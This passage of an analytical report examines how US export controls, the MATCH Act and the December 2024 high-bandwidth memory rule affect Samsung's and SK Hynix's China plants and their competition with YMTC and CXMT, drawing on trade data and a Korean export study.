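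The stronger claim, that Solidigm made the New York plants conditional on the Dalian licences, comes from unnamed sources, as does the explanation that Dalian's revenue was to help pay for the plants. SK Hynix had other sources of money. It had record earnings, and Nam's newspaper reported in October that the company had pledged to return $75 billion to its shareholders. SK Hynix may have been unwilling to risk its own money in New York without getting something in return.

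One of the people who told Reuters about the cancellation said that a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed to it. Prices fell across all NAND products in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. In October SK Hynix had already shelved a plan to list Solidigm on the stock market, which would have helped finance the expansion. The missing licences were probably an important cause, but it is impossible to say whether Solidigm would have built the plants if it had received them.

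Stangarone was right that licences and American investment would become part of the same negotiation. But in this case SK Hynix offered the investment, if the sources are correct, and Kessler would not relax the policy in return. In an Asia Times opinion piece, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, James Jungbok Lee (2026) saw the dispute as a conflict between the American aims of attracting chip factories and restricting China's access to chipmaking technology. In his article, Stangarone anticipated pressure on the Korean firms to serve the first aim, but not that the second might interfere with it.

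Washington was meanwhile using tariff threats to press for investment. According to Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, President Trump warned around the start of December that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. The US Trade Representative also proposed considering extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products. In 2025, Stangarone had mentioned the threat of chip tariffs as another complication for the two firms. SK Hynix has one American project under way, a $4 billion plant in Indiana for packaging high-bandwidth memory, but the plant will not make NAND.

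### Production in South Korea

Stangarone expected the firms to move some production home in the short term. SK Hynix had spare capacity at its M16 fab and was about to open another, M15X, in Cheongju, while Samsung was considering whether to resume building its P5 fab in Pyeongtaek.

There was little sign of such a move by August 2026. TrendForce estimated that China would account for 30–35% of SK Hynix's DRAM output that year, 35–40% of its NAND and 30–35% of Samsung's NAND. Bernstein's three estimates from September 2025 all fall within those ranges. The two firms may count output differently, which could hide a small shift but probably not a large one.

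The memory boom probably explains much of this. NAND prices rose from late 2025 until the autumn of 2026, and chips were in short supply, so the firms had good reason to keep all their plants busy. SK Hynix even wanted to increase production in Dalian. A weaker market in 2027, or a refusal to renew the annual licences, would be a better test of Stangarone's expectation.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The bill would press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment for China, which could affect the tools the Korean plants buy from other countries. The allies' controls could cover machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and South Korea might have to restrict its own toolmakers' exports.

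The draft exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned and foreign-operated plants in China. Nam says the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian could all qualify. But the clause refers only to "exports", so it may not cover repairs, calibration or software updates for machines already installed. Servicing was one of the first things the Korean plants risked losing in October 2022, when KLA prepared to withdraw its support.

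It is also unclear how the exemption would apply to Dalian's empty cleanroom, which is part of an existing plant but has no production line. Even if the exemption covered the cleanroom, it might not help SK Hynix much, because an exemption from new controls would not necessarily remove the existing need for American licences, which the company does not have.

The bill has advanced as part of the annual defence bill. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the defence bill, which drew a protest from Beijing (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

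On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed that three chip bills could be included. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The MATCH Act is presumably one of the three, since it was one of three bills that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress in November to pass. The final text was due within days, and until it appears the Korean firms cannot be sure the exemption has survived.

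## Do the controls weaken Korean chipmakers or protect them from Chinese competitors?

The American rules that complicate work at Korean chipmakers' plants in China also restrict the Chinese firms that compete with those chipmakers. In *Challenges for Korea's chipmakers*, an August 2023 Korea Times column that the Korea Economic Institute republished, Stangarone wrote that most of the debate had been about American subsidies and controls, but that the growth of a competitive Chinese chip industry could matter just as much.

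He gave the example of Apple, which in 2022 considered buying more than 40% of the NAND for its iPhones from YMTC. YMTC had held only 5% of the market the year before, but Apple had found that it could make good chips at a low price. The order would have taken future sales from Samsung and SK Hynix and shown other buyers that YMTC's chips were good enough for an iPhone. US export controls and political pressure ended the plan. The controls also made it doubtful that YMTC could equip its next plant. Stangarone concluded that South Korea had benefited.

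But the relief looked temporary. China had since given YMTC $7 billion in subsidies, and the company was reportedly working with Chinese toolmakers to equip the new plant. Stangarone also cited a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, which found that subsidies had made chips cheaper to produce in China than elsewhere. Even before the controls, Beijing wanted to be self-sufficient in memory chips, so it might have paid for YMTC's expansion anyway, but the controls gave YMTC a stronger reason to buy Chinese tools.

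### Market share and the bar on upgrades

By September 2025 Stangarone thought American policy was helping the Chinese firms. The Commerce Department had just said it would not license upgrades at the Korean firms' plants in China. He argued in The Diplomat that the plants would become less competitive over time and that Samsung and SK Hynix would have to keep giving up market share. Samsung wanted to make 286-layer NAND at Xi'an partly to compete with YMTC, which he said had begun making 294-layer chips. Moving production to South Korea would let the two firms make more advanced chips, but he did not think it would solve their problem with Chinese competition.

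Stangarone conceded that, to an extent, Chinese subsidies and Beijing's push for Chinese companies to use domestic chips would have produced the same result. He argued that barring upgrades would "hasten this process". That is more plausible than blaming Washington for the whole decline, but harder to test, because a falling Korean share would fit his argument even if the bar had no effect.

Most of Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory comes from plants outside China, where they can still install the newest American tools. YMTC and CXMT have no such plants. Restrictions on equipment should therefore hurt the Chinese firms more, unless Chinese toolmakers can supply replacements.

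### The comparison with Nvidia

Stangarone also thought Washington was contradicting itself. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, an AI processor less powerful than its best models, partly because this would keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips and slow their move to Chinese ones. With memory chips, he wrote, the United States seemed to be doing the opposite by making it harder for the Korean plants to compete with Chinese suppliers.

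The two policies are less inconsistent than Stangarone suggests. The H20 is a finished chip, whereas Samsung and SK Hynix's plants in China need tools, and a government can sensibly allow sales of chips while withholding tools. Washington also lets the two firms sell ordinary memory to China from their fabs in Korea, which is a closer parallel to selling the H20. Stangarone's point still has force if the firms cannot replace the Chinese plants' output at a competitive price. Chinese customers would then have less Korean memory to choose from and more reason to buy from YMTC and CXMT.

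### YMTC and CXMT in 2026

Stangarone wrote that YMTC had raised its share of world NAND production to 8% and planned to reach 15% by 2026. He also cited a projection that CXMT would make about as much DRAM as Micron within a year.

YMTC came close to its target. In the second quarter of 2026 it accounted for 14% of NAND shipments, behind Samsung with 25% and SK Hynix with 22%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Server-Led eSSDs Hit 48% of NAND Shipments; YMTC Enters Global Top Three* (2026). It ranked third by shipments but only fifth by revenue, because it sells mainly for consumer goods and sells few of the expensive drives used in data centres.

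YMTC's growth began too early for the bar on upgrades to explain it. New Kerala's *China's YMTC Nears Top 3 in NAND Market, Korean Giants Shift Strategy* put YMTC's share of shipments at about 10% in the first quarter of 2025 and 13% in the third, while the Korean plants still had their VEU status. If the two sources count shipments the same way, YMTC gained only about one percentage point in the next three quarters. Old equipment takes years to become a serious handicap, so Stangarone may still be right about the longer run.

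A memory shortage helped YMTC more in 2026. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will use between 50% and 70% of all memory chips produced that year. Samsung gave priority to DRAM, which was more profitable, and its share of NAND shipments fell from 32% in mid-2024 to 25% two years later. YMTC supplied Chinese electronics makers that were short of chips. Its first-quarter revenue reached $2.6 billion, up nearly 445% from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *YMTC NAND market share climbs to 13% as global competition intensifies* (2026). Much of that increase came from higher prices. Communications Today reported that YMTC's market share rose from 8% to 13% over the same period, which implies that total NAND revenue more than tripled.

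CXMT has also grown quickly, from less than 1% of the DRAM market in 2023. The table shows Counterpoint's figures for shares of DRAM revenue, as reported by Financial News (2026). The 2025 figures for the three largest firms are calculated from the changes that Financial News reported.

| Share of DRAM revenue | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% |
| SK Hynix | 39% | 25% |
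| Micron | 22% | 24% |
| CXMT | 4% | 10% |

CXMT's revenue was still less than half of Micron's, but this does not show whether it had matched Micron's output, since CXMT specialises in cheaper chips and Micron also sells high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In *CXMT*, TrendForce expected the company's output to grow faster than any competitor's in 2026. It attributed this growth to Chinese subsidies and a shortage of one type of phone memory, which arose when Korean and American suppliers moved production to other products. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, likewise notes in *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026) that the three leaders' move into HBM left room for CXMT in conventional DRAM.

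SK Hynix, which makes DRAM in China, lost fourteen points of market share, while Samsung, whose Chinese plant makes only NAND, gained some. This fits Stangarone's argument, but CSIS says that SK Hynix had also shifted most strongly from other DRAM to HBM, which probably reduced its revenue share when ordinary DRAM became scarce and expensive. CXMT gained only six points, less than half of what SK Hynix lost.

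Although both Korean firms lost market share, Sanjeev Rana of CLSA still considered them strong beneficiaries of the AI boom in June 2026, according to Lee Yeon-woo (2026) in *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck*. But a shortage can hide competitive weakness because customers will buy from almost anyone who has chips. According to TechNode, both firms told reporters that they had not expected Chinese memory makers to catch up so quickly.

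The controls have not stopped YMTC from expanding. Its third fab in Wuhan met Beijing's requirement that at least half of the equipment be Chinese and was due to start production in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time*. The company plans two more. Stangarone had written that YMTC would test a plant with only Chinese tools in 2026, which is a much higher share than half. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor at Sangmyung University, told New Kerala that NAND depends less than DRAM on the most advanced lithography. Chinese firms can therefore make more progress in NAND with the tools they have.

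Apple's interest in Chinese memory has returned. CSIS reports that the company has argued for limited use of Chinese chips to relieve the shortage. YMTC is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American supplies to it require a licence. Both YMTC and CXMT are on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose allowing the Chinese makers into the market, which suggests they think American restrictions still protect some of their sales.

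### A study of Korean chip exports

Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, tried to measure what the controls cost South Korea. The two economists work at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade. They used monthly export data from January 2018 to March 2024, which divide chips into detailed product categories, and estimated a gravity equation, a standard model of trade between countries:

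log(exports) = β₀ + β₁(after September 2020) + β₂(after October 2022) + β₃(after October 2023) + fixed effects + error

Each bracketed term equals one for controlled chips going to China or Hong Kong after that date, and zero otherwise. The fixed effects account for a country's usual demand for a product, changes in a given month that affect everything a country buys, and changes in a given month that affect a product everywhere. Each β measures how far exports of controlled chips to China departed from what these patterns would predict. The percentage change is exp(β) − 1.

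| Exports to China and Hong Kong after October 2022 | β | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, value | −0.147 | −13.7% |
| Memory, value | −0.385 | −31.9% |
| Memory, price per unit | −0.425 | −34.6% |
| Memory, quantity | 0.009 | not significant |

Kim and Cho also report declines of 26% for discrete devices (single components rather than whole circuits) other than transistors and diodes, and 43% for parts of discrete devices. Those figures are unconverted coefficients, which the formula converts to declines of about 23% and 35%. Kim and Cho found that the October 2023 rules had no significant effect on chip exports as a whole.

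Kim and Cho infer that Korean exporters moved to cheaper products to avoid the controls, because the price of memory fell while the quantity hardly changed. But the 2022 rules did not generally restrict sales of Korean memory to China, so it is unclear what exporters would have been avoiding. The controls may have had an indirect effect if Chinese firms that could no longer buy the best AI processors also needed less of the expensive memory used in AI servers.

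The memory downturn of 2022–23 is a serious rival explanation that Kim and Cho do not discuss. Their method accounts for a fall in memory prices that was the same everywhere, but not for one that was steeper in China. China assembles a large share of the world's phones, so a slump in consumer electronics could have hit Chinese orders harder than orders from American data centres. The AI boom also increased demand for HBM outside China in 2023. If the customs categories combine HBM with ordinary DRAM, the average price of memory going to China would have fallen relative to other markets even without export controls.

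The results for 2020 add to the doubt. The same method shows memory exports to China rising by about 33% after the United States tightened its rules on Huawei that year. Tighter controls are unlikely to have caused such a large increase, so the estimates probably also reflect swings in Chinese demand. Kim and Cho matched their data to the American control lists, but this does little to isolate the effect of the controls, because about 91% of Korean memory exports to China fell into a listed category.

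The controls may well explain part of the 31.9% decline, but the study cannot show how much. It also does not measure the controls' benefits, such as any sales that Samsung and SK Hynix kept because YMTC lost the Apple order.

### The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory

The controls on HBM directly took away Korean sales, but they also protected the product in which Korean firms had their largest lead over China. In September 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, pointed out that two of the three companies making HBM were Korean and said the technology should serve the United States and its allies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. No statement by Stangarone on HBM or the rule that followed has turned up, so the judgements below are other people's.

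The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) set the limit by memory bandwidth density, which is the amount of data a stack can transfer each second divided by its area. The rule covers anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so it covers a stack of 100 square millimetres that transfers more than 200 gigabytes per second. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

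The rule applies to HBM from South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make it with American equipment. Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China, even if the HBM was going to another country. They would normally approve licences for foreign-owned companies in China.

HBM packaged with a processor is exempt if the package's main function is processing, though the complete chip may still need a licence because of its computing power. BIS reasoned that HBM on its own was the greater concern, since Chinese companies such as Huawei needed imported stacks for their own AI chips.

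A narrow exception also covers older HBM with a density below 3.3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the seller to ship the stacks directly to the packaging site, without using a distributor. If an outside packaging site is not from the United States or a listed partner country, the seller must count the stacks in the finished products and investigate if more than 1% are missing. CSIS understood that only HBM2, introduced in 2016, would qualify.

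### What the HBM rule cost Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix. China took about 20% of Samsung's HBM exports, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*, while SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to the United States and could not keep up with demand there. South Korea's industry ministry expected only a limited effect. It said Samsung's sales of lower-grade HBM to China were small relative to its total sales, and exporters could switch to forms the rule allowed.

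The Washington analyst Ray Wang was more concerned, calling Samsung "a big loser" in *Export Controls and HBM*. He wrote that China had provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024 and that the rule now banned those sales. It probably did not ban all of them, because the Asia Business Daily linked Samsung's exposure to the H20, and the rule exempted HBM inside that processor. Wang also estimated that Chinese AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure unless it includes memory for the H20 or HBM that Chinese firms were stockpiling.

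The exemption helped only while Nvidia could ship its processors, and in April 2025 Washington restricted the H20 too. The Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of Easing US Export Controls to China* estimates that the restriction affected about 8 million units of HBM and cost Korean companies $1.6 billion in exports. Samsung's total sales in China the year before were about $45.8 billion, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025). The ministry's word "limited" therefore seems fair for the industry as a whole, though not for Samsung's HBM business. Some of the loss may have been temporary, since Washington allowed H20 sales again that summer.

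Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the rule took effect. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that Huawei and others bought 7 million Samsung HBM stacks in the month before, probably for more than $1 billion. Huawei and Baidu had already stored 6 million while American officials were signalling that controls were coming. The combined stock would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. So the rule first brought Samsung a rush of orders, and Huawei kept using Samsung's stacks in production after the ban.

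Some companies also abused the exemption for packaged memory. Several Taiwanese firms reportedly attached Samsung's HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes this trade has since stopped.

### CXMT's progress in HBM

Two Korean experts expected the rule to help South Korea but raised different concerns. Kim Hyeong-joon, who heads a Korean semiconductor research foundation, expected it to delay China and help Korean companies widen their lead, according to The Korea Times' *US export ban on China-bound HBM likely to have mixed impact* (2024). But he worried about losing one of the largest markets for HBM. Kwon Hyuk-jun, a professor of semiconductor engineering, thought the policy would benefit South Korea but warned against relying too much on American customers.

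The lead appears to have narrowed instead. In December 2024, Wang estimated that CXMT was six to eight years behind the leading firms because it had only recently begun mass production of HBM2. In February 2026, AI Frontiers put the gap at three to four years. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because Wang compared when companies began mass production, while AI Frontiers' figure refers to a generation that CXMT was still developing. Even so, Castro and Kim (2026) also reported in July, in *What China's HBM Catch-Up Should Teach Korea*, that CXMT was moving faster than many in Seoul had expected.

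The Korean firms are still well ahead. CXMT has been trying to make HBM3, which is no longer the newest generation. SK Hynix has shipped samples of HBM4E, according to The Korea Times' *What China’s HBM catch-up should teach Korea*. AI Frontiers roughly estimated that Chinese makers could supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model. It called the estimate highly uncertain and expected Chinese demand to be far greater.

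Because the rule blocks imports, CXMT has gained customers who would otherwise have preferred Samsung's memory. Wang had expected Chinese chip designers to turn to domestic HBM for this reason. But restrictions on tools make it harder for CXMT to serve these customers, because it has relied heavily on imported equipment, including lithography machines from ASML. According to an analysis that AI Frontiers cites, CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM until 2026 or 2027, after which it will struggle to increase production or move to newer generations.
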